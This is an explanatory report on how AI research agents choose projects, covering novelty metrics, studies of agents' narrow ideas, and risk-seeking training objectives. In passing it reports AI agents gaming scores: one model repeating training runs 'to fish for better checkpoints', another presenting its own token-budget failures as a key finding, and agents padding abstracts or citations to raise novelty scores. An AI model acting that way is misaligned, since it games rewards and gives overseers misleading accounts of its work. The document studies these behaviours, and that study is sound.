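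Experts may also fail to separate novelty from general quality. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics (2026)* tested several automatic metrics on papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, using the 100 papers that reviewers had rated most novel and the 100 they had rated least novel in each of two categories. One metric seemed to do well, but the conference had rejected nearly all the papers that reviewers agreed lacked novelty, so a metric that merely recognised good papers would have looked just as successful. Among accepted papers alone, no metric clearly correlated with the reviewers' ratings. Each category had fewer than a hundred accepted papers, so the test could have missed a weak relationship, but the earlier success was clearly not good evidence that the metric could detect novelty.

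Experts can agree more when the question is narrower. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas (2025)*, two researchers judged ideas as simply novel or not, using only a shared set of earlier papers. Their agreement was 0.68, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the usual disagreement about novelty therefore probably arises because reviewers have read different papers. Software can help with this by finding the relevant ones.

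The way authors describe their work may also sway language models. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, had ChatGPT score 99,245 articles from the UK's national research assessment and looked for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. Articles with such a phrase had higher average scores in all four main subject groups, and in 30 of 34 fields the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. The study doesn't prove that the words raised the scores, because these phrases may be more common in truly novel papers. It is still a reason for caution with AI agents, since an agent trying to get a high score can easily add "for the first time" to every abstract.

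### Novelty, risk and worth

A project is worth the risk if its chance of success and its payoff are large enough to justify its cost. Novelty is a different property from either, so even a perfect measure of novelty would not identify the projects worth funding.

| Project | Novelty | Project risk | Worth if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis, as it looked in 2025 | Low for the question, unknown for the method | High | Very high |
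| Repeating an influential drug trial | Low | Low | High |
| Measuring the boiling points of 1,000 untried mixtures | High | Low | Low |
| Testing a new theory of what causes a common disease | High | High | Very high |

The Riemann hypothesis was 166 years old in 2025, so a metric that rewarded new questions would have ranked it near the bottom. Boiling points that are new to science would probably interest nobody.

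Novelty may still be related to risk on average, because there is less evidence that an untried method works. But novelty can also mean that a new area still has easy results to find. The first people to use a new type of microscope, for example, often find something with almost every sample. Treating a high novelty score as proof of risk-taking would reward a laboratory as much for this safe work as for a long shot.

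### What a novelty metric can do

A metric is most useful for describing a large portfolio after the fact. If each paper's score has an independent random error of 20 points out of 100, the average of 400 papers has an error of only 1 point. A director could use this average to check whether this year's projects were closer to existing work than last year's, or whether one group of agents was more conventional than another. Averaging doesn't remove errors in the same direction, which is why the missing references caused so much trouble. Comparisons are safer between projects from the same field and period.

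Metrics can also flag possible duplicates. A program turns the text of each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the earlier papers or other proposals with the most similar lists. This would be valuable when many agents work at once, since copies of one model tend to choose the same projects. Checking a false alarm takes someone a few minutes. But the program would also flag deliberate replications, and it might miss old results described in unfamiliar language.

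The evidence for novelty scores is weakest when they are used to rank proposals. The main tests used published papers, and none shows that a high novelty score predicts a valuable result. Anyone whose funding depends on the score also has a reason to manipulate it. Demes, whose organisation runs the open research database OpenAlex and is considering whether to publish LENS scores, raises this problem. If the method is public, people can check it, but they can also write proposals to suit it. Agents writing proposals can test hundreds of versions against a public metric in an afternoon, which no human applicant could do.

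A laboratory could make more modest use of novelty by putting its most novel proposals in a separate group, with a fixed share of the budget, and having reviewers compare them only with one another. If reviewers mark down all very novel proposals by about the same amount, the penalty would no longer affect which of them get funded. Reviewers could reject those with obvious flaws and leave the rest to a lottery, as Fang and colleagues suggest for grants. The laboratory would need to keep some human control over which proposals enter the group, because otherwise its agents could get ordinary projects into it by citing journals from unrelated fields.

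## What AI agents choose when the choice is theirs

A laboratory may let agents choose their own projects because it trusts their judgment, or because nobody has time to choose for them. In 2026 several teams tested what agents choose, mostly by having them write many proposals and comparing these with human papers. The agents tended to propose small extensions of existing work, and their proposals resembled each other more than human papers do. But people had usually picked the field, and often a few starting papers, so the agents had less freedom than a working scientist.

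### Ideas from five starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. For each idea, an agent read the titles and abstracts of five related papers and proposed one new project, with a question and a method. Tang and Yang combined five language models with five frameworks, the software that organises a model's work. In the simplest framework, the model answered once. In the other four, it revised its idea over several rounds, worked through the problem, method and experiment in turn, acted out a conversation between a postdoc and a doctoral student, or ran a tournament between rival hypotheses. These four also let the model search for more papers, but only those that already existed when the starting papers came out.

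Tang and Yang compared the ideas using a list of numbers that represents each text's meaning. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the *cosine distance* between two arrows is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

| Measure | Calculation | Agents | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Average distance between two ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
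| Distance from sources | Distance from an idea to the average of its five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Frontier coverage | Share of the field's most common keywords in the following year that the ideas include | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Likely impact | Citation score of the 20 human papers most similar to the idea | 0.387 | 0.492 |

For breadth, the human papers are a sample of the starting papers, with as many papers as there are ideas. For the other measures, they are later papers that cited at least one starting paper.

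The ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, a modest gap that appeared with every framework and every model. Some of the gap may be due to style, since a few models filling in similar templates will sound alike even when their ideas differ. Using several models closed only about a third of the gap, with an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from different models.

The agents' ideas were also about a fifth closer to their sources than the later human papers were. Style can't easily explain this, because a difference in style between the agents and the papers should have made the distance larger. But the comparison is not quite fair to the agents, because a human paper on another topic may cite one of the five starting papers for a minor point, while the model in the simplest framework was told to ground its idea in all the literature provided.

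Frontier coverage is a poor test of whether an agent pursues long shots. Tang and Yang defined the frontier as the top 10% of keywords by frequency in the following year's papers, so it consists of popular topics. An agent that proposed only projects nobody else would pursue could score close to zero. These agents' proposals stayed close to older papers, however, so their low coverage probably doesn't mean they were pursuing long shots.

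The impact measure is the weakest of the four. It compares the citations of an idea's neighbours with the later human papers' own citations. But a paper's neighbours predict its citations only weakly (a correlation of 0.155, where 1 is perfect). The agents' overall score is also lower than the score of each of the five frameworks, which is odd for an average.

Mathematics was the only field where the agents' ideas were not more concentrated than human papers, and the only one where their likely impact was not significantly lower. Tang and Yang's results don't show why, and mathematics supplied only 10 of the 155 research areas. Even in mathematics, the agents' ideas stayed closer to their sources than human work did and nearly always kept an existing question. So the exception doesn't show that agents choose mathematical problems as widely as mathematicians do. The proofs of autumn 2026 don't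 show it either, because people had picked most of those problems.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Four of the five were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems that leading laboratories use for research. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, seems to have produced only about 1% of the ideas. This estimate assumes that the four open models ran every framework on all 11,520 sets of starting papers, which would account for 230,400 of the 232,800 runs. GPT-5.4's ideas had the largest shortfall in breadth (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers), although they were the only ones that equalled human work in likely impact. This is weak evidence that a better model doesn't automatically explore more widely.

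### New methods for old questions

Tang and Yang also had a language model split each idea into a research question and one or more methods, then check whether each appeared in the five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a new question, while 90.4% contained a new method. New questions were much more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. Kanke's agents also seldom opened a new direction.

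Agents that are free to choose their own work mainly choose an approach, and they take the problem from whatever they have just read. Whoever picks the reading therefore strongly influences which problem the agent works on, even if that person believes the agent is choosing for itself.

The instructions also discouraged long shots. All five frameworks included instructions to be novel, but most also included instructions to be practical. One limited proposals to what an academic laboratory had the resources to do, and another specified "a very simple experiment". A human scientist with those instructions would probably avoid the hardest problems too. Tang and Yang also did not estimate any idea's chance of success, so their results show that the ideas were close to existing work but not how much project risk the agents would accept.

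### Comparing proposals with the following year's papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom and compared their proposals with what researchers did next. Agents running on six language models could search the literature up to the end of 2025. They wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The team compared these proposals with papers that the same research communities published between January and August 2026.

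One score measured citation overlap by dividing the number of papers that two documents both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. Two documents that each cite 30 papers and share 10 would score 10/50, or 20%. The team paired each proposal with the closest human paper and each human paper with the closest proposal, then combined the results. The other score measured ideas. A language model summarised each document under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model then judged how many of these parts of each human paper a proposal had matched, with rarer kinds of match counting for more.

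Human papers don't match one another very closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used how closely the 2026 papers matched one another as the human level. In machine learning systems, that level was about 21% for citations and 14% for ideas. Across all areas, the agents reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. In tests with two of the models, the match levelled off far below the human level even with groups of proposals up to 17 times larger.

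The agents matched human papers more often on problems than on approaches. With Llama 4 Scout and no assigned topic, the proposals in machine learning systems matched 7% of the human papers' problems but less than 1% of their approaches. Human papers also match one another more often on problems (28%) than on approaches (4%), because an approach is more specific. This is consistent with Tang and Yang's finding. The agents often took up a familiar problem and added a method that was not in their sources, but researchers usually went on to use a different one.

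Zhong and colleagues also varied what the agents knew about their area. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they counted the different tasks and methods in its proposals on automated research, matching the number of proposals to the number of human papers.

| What the agents had | Different tasks | Different methods | Different task–method pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definition of the area | 36 | 103 | 710 |
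| A list of common tasks and methods, showing how crowded each was | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| One assigned topic each | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| One assigned topic each, plus other agents' earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |
| Human papers, for comparison | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |

In the first row, where the agents came closest to choosing freely, they covered fewer than a fifth as many tasks as the human papers. Showing them which directions were crowded made almost no difference, but assigning topics more than tripled the number of tasks. Agents given both topics and access to earlier proposals combined tasks and methods in more ways than people did. But they covered only about half of the human combinations, weighted by how often people used them, and matched barely more human ideas.

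### Whether unmatched proposals are good long shots

Matching human choices is a doubtful standard for an agent that is supposed to take long shots. If most researchers avoid a project because it will probably fail, an agent gets no credit for proposing it. Human researchers also have careers to protect, so their papers may reflect caution as well as good judgment. And eight months of publications would include few ambitious projects that began in 2026, since most take longer.

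The model rankings suggest that matching human ideas isn't a good measure of quality either. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating of the six models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but reviewers rated its proposals highest of the six, only slightly below the human papers.

Zhong and colleagues used the expert review to test whether unmatched proposals were good ideas that researchers had overlooked. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents on a scale of 0 to 100 without knowing their source. The documents were split evenly between agents' proposals and 2026 papers, and half of each type had a match of the other type.

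| Documents | Contribution | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a match | 53.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Proposals with a match | 45.5 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Human papers without a match | 54.5 | 72.4 | 49.0 |
| Proposals without a match | 45.1 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

The unmatched proposals had the lowest scores, but their overall rating was only about one point below that of the matched proposals. The difference in expected success was larger. A lower chance of success is acceptable in a long shot if success would be worth more, but the reviewers rated the contribution of the two groups almost equally, so on average the unmatched proposals looked like worse bets.

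This addresses much of the worry about matching, but not all of it. The review included only 48 unmatched proposals. If one in fifty such proposals were a potential breakthrough, a sample of 48 would have a 38% chance of containing none. Even if it contained one, raising that proposal's rating from 38 to 100 would increase the average by only 1.3 points. The average is therefore a poor measure of a set of long shots, because the set's value depends on its best members.

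The reviewers may also have undervalued unusual ideas, as reviewers seem to have done in the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues. In a much larger survey (Evans 2026, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*), 6,749 scientists judged AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. In the IdeaTaste review, the experts labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so hiding the source did not fully work. A proposal is also at a disadvantage against a published paper, because researchers seldom publish projects that failed completely.

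A better test would be to fund a random sample of the unmatched proposals and see what came of them. That would be expensive if people did the research but might be affordable if agents did it, at least in computer science.

### A society of 936 agent-written studies

Proposals show what agents intend to do, but an agent may change its plans once it starts work. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), agents at 35 human-run laboratories spent twelve weeks carrying out their own studies. They shared a chat system and a server for papers, and they produced 936 studies with code and data. The human operators provided hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most of their experiments concerned small open language models.

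Two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints from the same months. They rated the agents' work about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Both deficits are small, and AI judges are not reliable on novelty. The agents' advantage in overall quality came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

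The gap was much larger in a second comparison, which covered continual learning, the agents' largest line of research. Continual learning is the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones.

| Share of papers on continual learning | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
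| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

These human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, whose reviewers look for new methods and improved results, while the agents' studies had not been through any such selection. The true difference between agents and ordinary human researchers is therefore probably smaller than in the table, but a difference this large is hard to explain by selection alone. Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test setup they had built themselves and stopped there. Where agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

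Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, but this is weak evidence that the agents favored long shots, because most of these projects had little project risk. The community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, so an agent could expect to finish with something to report whatever happened. Many of those reports were worth less than they seemed, because of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the failure to find a significant effect as proof that there was none.

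The experiment did not show what the agents would have done if they had received credit for new methods instead. A laboratory that rewards careful diagnosis should expect a lot of it from both agents and people.

### Agents with time and a budget to invent something

In Epoch AI's November 2026 round of tests, which tried newer models on its own staff's work, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Relying on the first attempt tends to produce ordinary ideas, because the first idea a model produces is usually one to which it assigns a high probability. A researcher who writes down ten ideas and drops the nine most obvious may still end up with a bad project, but can at least compare it with the other nine.

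In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Even an agent that chooses well at the start may abandon a good direction or pursue a worthless one if it makes this kind of mistake.

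Epoch AI also ran a test that explicitly asked for an invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new technique for the later stages of training a model. They compared the results with the improvement from a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Only GPT-5.6 Sol made any real improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Its gain was 15% of the human technique's, after an adjustment for its slower training.

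When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". So even though the agents were told to invent something and had thousands of dollars of computing, they spent part of their budget raising the score of an existing idea instead of trying another.

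There were only two models and one task, so the size of the shortfall may differ elsewhere. In the follow-up tests, newer models that had probably learned about the human technique in training still failed to match its results. This suggests that a modest project may be the better choice for some agents. If an agent is bad at carrying out ambitious ideas, it is less likely than a human expert to succeed with a long shot. None of these studies can show whether an agent is too cautious or has judged its own abilities correctly.

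### Scientists who use AI

Human science may also be getting narrower as scientists use AI, but in that case people still choose what to study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics they covered as a group was 4.6% smaller. Most of the AI in those papers was machine learning that scientists used for tasks such as classifying images or predicting molecular structures, not for suggesting what to study.

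Hao and colleagues found that work using AI was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. This fits the drift towards convenient problems that Bisht and colleagues warn about, which can happen even if AI is able to come up with original ideas. But AI may not have caused the concentration, because scientists who already work in data-rich areas have the most use for AI.

Evans also studied human research, using 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the range of ideas contracted and claims that something has no effect became much rarer. Chatbots suggest ideas and write text, so they could have contributed more directly than the earlier tools. But comparing the years before and after one event can't rule out other causes, such as changes in funding or in what journals accept. The two studies also share an author, so they are not fully independent.

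These findings matter to anyone who wants people to keep choosing the research problems. A scientist who picks from a chatbot's list still makes the choice, but the list may be as narrow as the agents' own choices.

### What the experiments can say about the causes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the narrowness of agents' ideas, and the experiments test some of them much better than others.

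One explanation is that models learn from published papers and reproduce the combinations most common there. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports four attempts at autonomous research on machine learning, three of which failed, and lists bias toward the training data as a recurring problem. The overlap between different companies' models also fits this explanation, because those models learn from much of the same text. But in Tang and Yang's experiment, the models also read the same starting papers and followed the same instructions, which alone could produce the overlap. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different collections of papers, and none of these studies did that.

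Missing the latest research is a less likely reason that agents choose differently from people. In IdeaTaste, two models whose training ended before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while four newer models that might have seen the 2026 papers reached 14%. This is evidence against the view that more up-to-date agents would choose as people do, but it doesn't show that newer training data makes ideas worse, because the models differ in many other ways.

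Another possible explanation is *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to give answers that people or automatic tests prefer. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to suggest any of ten projects, and raters slightly prefer one. If training keeps rewarding the preferred answer, the model may end up suggesting that project nearly every time. Giving the same task to a model before and after post-training would test this explanation, but these studies compared only finished models.

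Evans provides indirect evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Models that reason at length before answering explored a wider range of hypotheses than other models, even though developers usually give reasoning models more reinforcement learning. Either post-training doesn't always narrow a model's ideas, or the extra reasoning makes up for the loss. Neither kind of model suggested unprompted that an effect might not exist, while human scientists did so more freely.

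The evidence on instructions is better, because Tang and Yang ran the same models in different frameworks. In the framework with the simulated postdoc, agents were told to produce an idea "unlike anything seen before", and their ideas were almost as far from their sources as the human papers were (0.382, compared with 0.410). But the ideas were also more alike than any other framework's, with a breadth of 0.541. The wording of the instructions may have contributed to the similarity, since it specified machine learning models and datasets even when the field was medicine or sociology.

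Searching for more papers seems to help agents move away from their starting papers, but not choose more varied ideas. In Tang and Yang's study, the only framework without a search tool stayed closest to the starting papers, at 0.265. It was also the only one in which the model answered in a single step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of having more time to revise. In IdeaTaste, agents with assigned topics often cited a wider range of papers than human researchers did, but their ideas still repeated one another more, so narrow reading can't fully explain the repetition.

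Giving agents different topics spreads out their choices much more than giving them all the same advice or information. This is the clearest result, and it fits the evidence that copies of one model make similar choices unless each starts from something different.

Assigned topics don't make agents bolder, though. A thousand agents on a thousand topics may still each choose the safest project available, which would leave a laboratory with a broad portfolio and hardly any long shots. To find out whether agents avoid risky projects, researchers would have to offer them projects with known odds and payoffs and change only the odds. The studies of proposals did not do this, because nobody knew the odds of the projects the agents passed over.

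## How an appetite for risk can be specified and trained

Assigning topics spreads agents out but doesn't make them take more risks. A laboratory that wants more long shots has to change the agent's instructions, change how the agent searches during a run, or train a model with a reward that favours rare, large successes. Instructions are the easiest to change and to undo. A badly chosen reward does the most damage because training changes the model itself.

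### Instructions and scoring rubrics

Asking a model for novelty has some effect. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to move models away from obvious ideas, and found that blunt words such as "wild" or "unconventional" seemed to matter more than elaborate creativity methods designed for people. But no single prompt did best on all of the number, novelty, rarity and variety of ideas. A survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), reports that creativity instructions raised an average novelty score only from 3.78 to 4.05, and concludes that prompts mostly rearrange what a model already knows.

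Repeating the request can even make ideas more alike. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a model refined ideas for new products, and many ended up with the same few features, particularly scents. A model that adds a scent to every product has arguably followed its instructions each time. Tang and Yang's agents had a similar problem when told to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before".

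An agent prompted for novel ideas need not propose a long shot, even if it follows the prompt perfectly, because a novel project can still be likely to succeed. A laboratory that wants its agent to take risks should state the lowest acceptable chance of success, the payoff that would justify those odds, and how much the agent may spend before it has to show some evidence. The agent still has to estimate the odds, and nobody has shown that agents can do this well for long shots.

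Scoring rubrics can unintentionally discourage long shots. Suppose a reviewer marks proposals from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for significance, then adds the marks. The long shot from the budget of 100 units might get 1 for feasibility and 5 for significance, while the incremental project gets 5 and 2. The incremental project wins by 7 to 6, although the long shot has the higher expected payoff per unit, 1.0 compared with 0.8. A five-point scale cannot show that one payoff is 500 times larger than the other. The reviewer should instead estimate each project's expected payoff per unit.

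### Starting again during a run

An agent that begins with a bold idea may still spend days making small improvements to it. Papailiopoulos and colleagues had a model compare the approaches behind an agent's successive solutions, and found that each run mostly stayed close to a few related ideas. Their remedy, *fork-and-flush*, makes several copies of the agent's files and gives each copy to a new agent with an empty conversation, so the new agents can build on the earlier work without seeing the reasoning that produced it.

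A run starts with four agents, each with about 6% of the computing budget. The one with the best score continues alone. When the run has used a third of its budget, and again at two-thirds, four fresh agents start from the leader's files, and the best of them takes over. About 54% of the budget therefore goes to agents whose work is thrown away.

The researchers tested this on 13 automatically scored research and engineering tasks. They rescaled the scores so they could average them across tasks with different units.

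| Method, with equal computing | All 13 tasks | The 11 shorter tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four separate runs | 0.54 | not given |
| Fresh conversation, no parallel agents | not given | 0.55 |
| Parallel agents that keep the conversation | not given | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Fork-and-flush improved on the single run by 66.0% and on the best of four by 44.4%. These percentages depend on the rescaling, which can make a small gain look large. The average score rose only from 72.59 to 72.81 on one task, but from 23.71 to 57.46 on another. Still, fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks, which is good evidence that it helps.

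Selecting the best branch probably helps less with the hardest long shots, because if every attempt at a conjecture makes no progress, no branch is better than the others. In a separate test on logic puzzles of adjustable size, runs of the same model differed most when the model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver, and hardly differed when the puzzles were trivial or hopeless.

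Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, go further and also discard the files, except for the best solution so far. They found that agents became more cautious as their history grew. In a team working on a programming contest problem, the typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and the reasoning behind it from about 28,000 tokens to 7,000. They then continued a stalled team in two ways. Keeping the history improved the score by 1.4% and cost $24.67, while forgetting improved it by 9.2% and cost $15.32. The size of the gain is uncertain because each was repeated only three times. Across four tasks, though, 32 of 36 resets led to a new best solution within the next round.

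Forgetting seems to conflict with the advice to publish failures, but a laboratory can keep a complete record without showing it to every agent.

### Keeping a taste after a failure

Resets need a score to identify the best work so far. Many research questions have no score, and on those agents tend to have the opposite problem of giving up too soon. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studied this in Station, a simulated research community in which six agents run experiments and publish papers for one another. Each agent gets one turn per tick, the simulation's unit of time.

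Station has two ways of making agents persist. An agent must commit to a research direction for at least 60 ticks, and a supervising agent rejects almost every request to change it earlier. Every 50 ticks, the agent must also review its own work as if it were an outside expert, using a prompt drawn at random from a pool. One prompt has the agent consider whether it has a distinct research taste or just follows trends, and adopt a guiding belief like those of leading researchers in the field. The prompt's example is Geoffrey Hinton's belief that AI should learn from how the brain works. The agent then writes a policy for keeping this taste after its next failed experiment. Another prompt has the agent look for risky ideas within its current direction.

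Du and Chung gave Station the questions from three recent AI papers and measured what share of the papers' findings it rediscovered. It found 62.7%, while the rival systems found 14.4% to 20.6%. On one question, removing both the supervisor and the reflections reduced Station's share from 75.8% to 57.9%. That was still far above the best rival's 19.2%, so most of Station's advantage on that question came from something else.

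The experiment barely tests the taste prompt. The pool contains eleven prompts, and an agent lasts at most 150 ticks, long enough for about three reflections. If each prompt is equally likely, only about one agent in four would get the taste prompt. Rediscovery is also a poor test of boldness, since people had already shown that the questions could be answered. When an author of one of the papers rated 24 of the agents' other proposals, 75% scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

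Station's commitments are compatible with forgetting because the two apply to different levels of choice. A laboratory can work on the same question for months while regularly giving it to new agents that have no attachment to the last method.

### Learning taste from citations

A laboratory can also train a model to judge which ideas are worth computing time. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) adds such a model to an agent's search. The agent then needed about 15 hours to match what it had achieved in 24 hours without the model. But the model can only choose among ideas the agent already has.

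In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) train a judge and a model that proposes ideas. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, uses citations as the feedback. From 2.1 million papers, they built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other.

The judge reads the two papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. Training rewards it with 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. To test it, Tong and colleagues showed it each of 1,000 new pairs in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if it chose the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The most accurate judge, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.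 That difference is only 11 pairs in 1,000, so the main achievement is that training brought a much smaller model to about the same accuracy. The judge was equally accurate on papers from 2025, after its training data ended.

The judge then becomes a *reward model*, a model whose predictions of a preference serve as the score for training another model. The second model reads a paper and writes several follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with every other. With *G* ideas in the group, the reward for idea *i* is its win rate:

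r_i = (number of wins for idea i) / (G − 1)

Training makes the model more likely to produce ideas with high win rates. Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that hadn't been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Much of the improvement therefore came from practice at winning comparisons, and less of it from the citation data. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so it isn't known whether the trained model's ideas lead to better research.

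### Why citations are a poor target for long shots

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it can be expected to receive over time:

I(p) = Σ E[c_t(p)]

Here *c_t* is the number of new citations in year *t*. In principle this definition can favour a long shot. Suppose a risky project has a 2% chance of producing a paper with 5,000 citations and otherwise produces nothing, while a safe project always produces a paper with 50. The risky project has an expected 100 citations, twice as many as the safe one.

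The training data contain only finished papers, so a judge trained on them learns something about the payoff of success but nothing about the chance of it. The proposing model can therefore win by describing an impressive result that nobody could achieve.

Adding failed projects to the data, with zero citations each, would create a different problem, because comparing pairs favors projects that usually win, even if a project that rarely wins is worth more on average. The judge predicts which of two projects will have more citations, and the safe project will have more 98% of the time. A judge that always picked the more likely winner would choose the safe project every time, leaving the long shot with a win rate of zero in the tournament. A laboratory could avoid this by having the judge predict the chance of success and the size of the payoff separately.

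Citations also arrive late for some of the most novel work, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Citation counts partly reflect how many people work on a topic, so training thousands of agents to seek citations would send more agents to topics that are already crowded.

### Three training objectives

Even with a perfect score for each project, training also depends on how a developer combines the scores. Write *r* for the score of one attempt and E for the average over everything the model might try. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the mean score:

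J_mean = E[r]

*Best of k* maximizes the expected top score among *k* attempts:

J_k = E[max(r_1, …, r_k)]

The *entropic objective* uses every score but gives much more weight to high ones:

J_β = (1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

β sets the appetite for risk. When β is close to zero, the entropic objective almost equals the mean score. As β grows, the objective approaches the highest score the model can reach, and a negative β makes the objective risk-averse. The table applies these objectives to the two methods from the case for long shots, one that always scores 0.6 and one that scores 1 with a 5% chance and 0 otherwise.

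| Objective | Reliable method | Risky method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Best of 50 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Entropic, β = 5 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Entropic, β = 10 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

The entropic objective prefers the risky method once β is above about 7.5.

The difference also affects which attempts training reinforces. Suppose that out of ten attempts, five score 0, four score 0.6 and one scores 1. With the mean objective, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average of 0.34, so training makes both the four decent attempts (+0.26 each) and the best one (+0.66) more likely. With the entropic objective and β = 8, the best attempt gets a weight of +0.95, but the decent ones get −0.08 each, so training discourages them.

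*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) shows that training a research agent to maximize mean reward can narrow the range of ideas it proposes. A model proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model, software ran each idea, and the result became the reward. The average reward rose, but the best reward showed no clear improvement. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of the same two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. The model also reasoned for less time, probably because elaborate ideas failed to run more often and so received no reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the mean causes this narrowing even when learning works perfectly.

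### Results with risk-seeking objectives

Several teams have trained models for best of *k*, mostly on mathematics and code. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) develops a version for graded scores, such as the share of tests a program passes. As *RSPO* (2025) explains, the simplest method gives all *k* attempts the best one's score, so training reinforces bad attempts that happened to be grouped with a good one. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a correction meant to make training for best of *k* more stable.

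The benefits are not guaranteed. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that ordinary training remained a strong competitor and that one version of the *k*-attempt method was only slightly better. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work in which ordinary training fell short on best of *k*, but notes that the theory is incomplete.

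The evidence for the entropic objective is clearer. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first tested it on a toy problem with 100 options. The best option was worth 1, but the program started out strongly biased toward one worth 0.6. It never left that option with the mean objective, but it found the best one with β of 4 or more. Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models on mathematics. The entropic objective consistently raised the chance that at least one of many answers was correct, without making single answers less accurate. They also proved that raising β too far slows learning.

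In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) come closest to training for a long shot. They train a model on a single open problem while the model tries to solve it, and keep only the best solution. Each problem took about 25,600 attempts and cost roughly $500. The method beat the best known results on most of the problems they tried, including one that Erdős posed in 1955. They compared objectives on one task, writing a fast program for a graphics chip.

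| Version | Best running time, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Entropic, with β adjusted during training | 1,203 |
| Entropic, with β fixed | 1,484 |
| Mean score | 1,986 |
| No training, but attempts build on earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Entropic with adjusted β, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |

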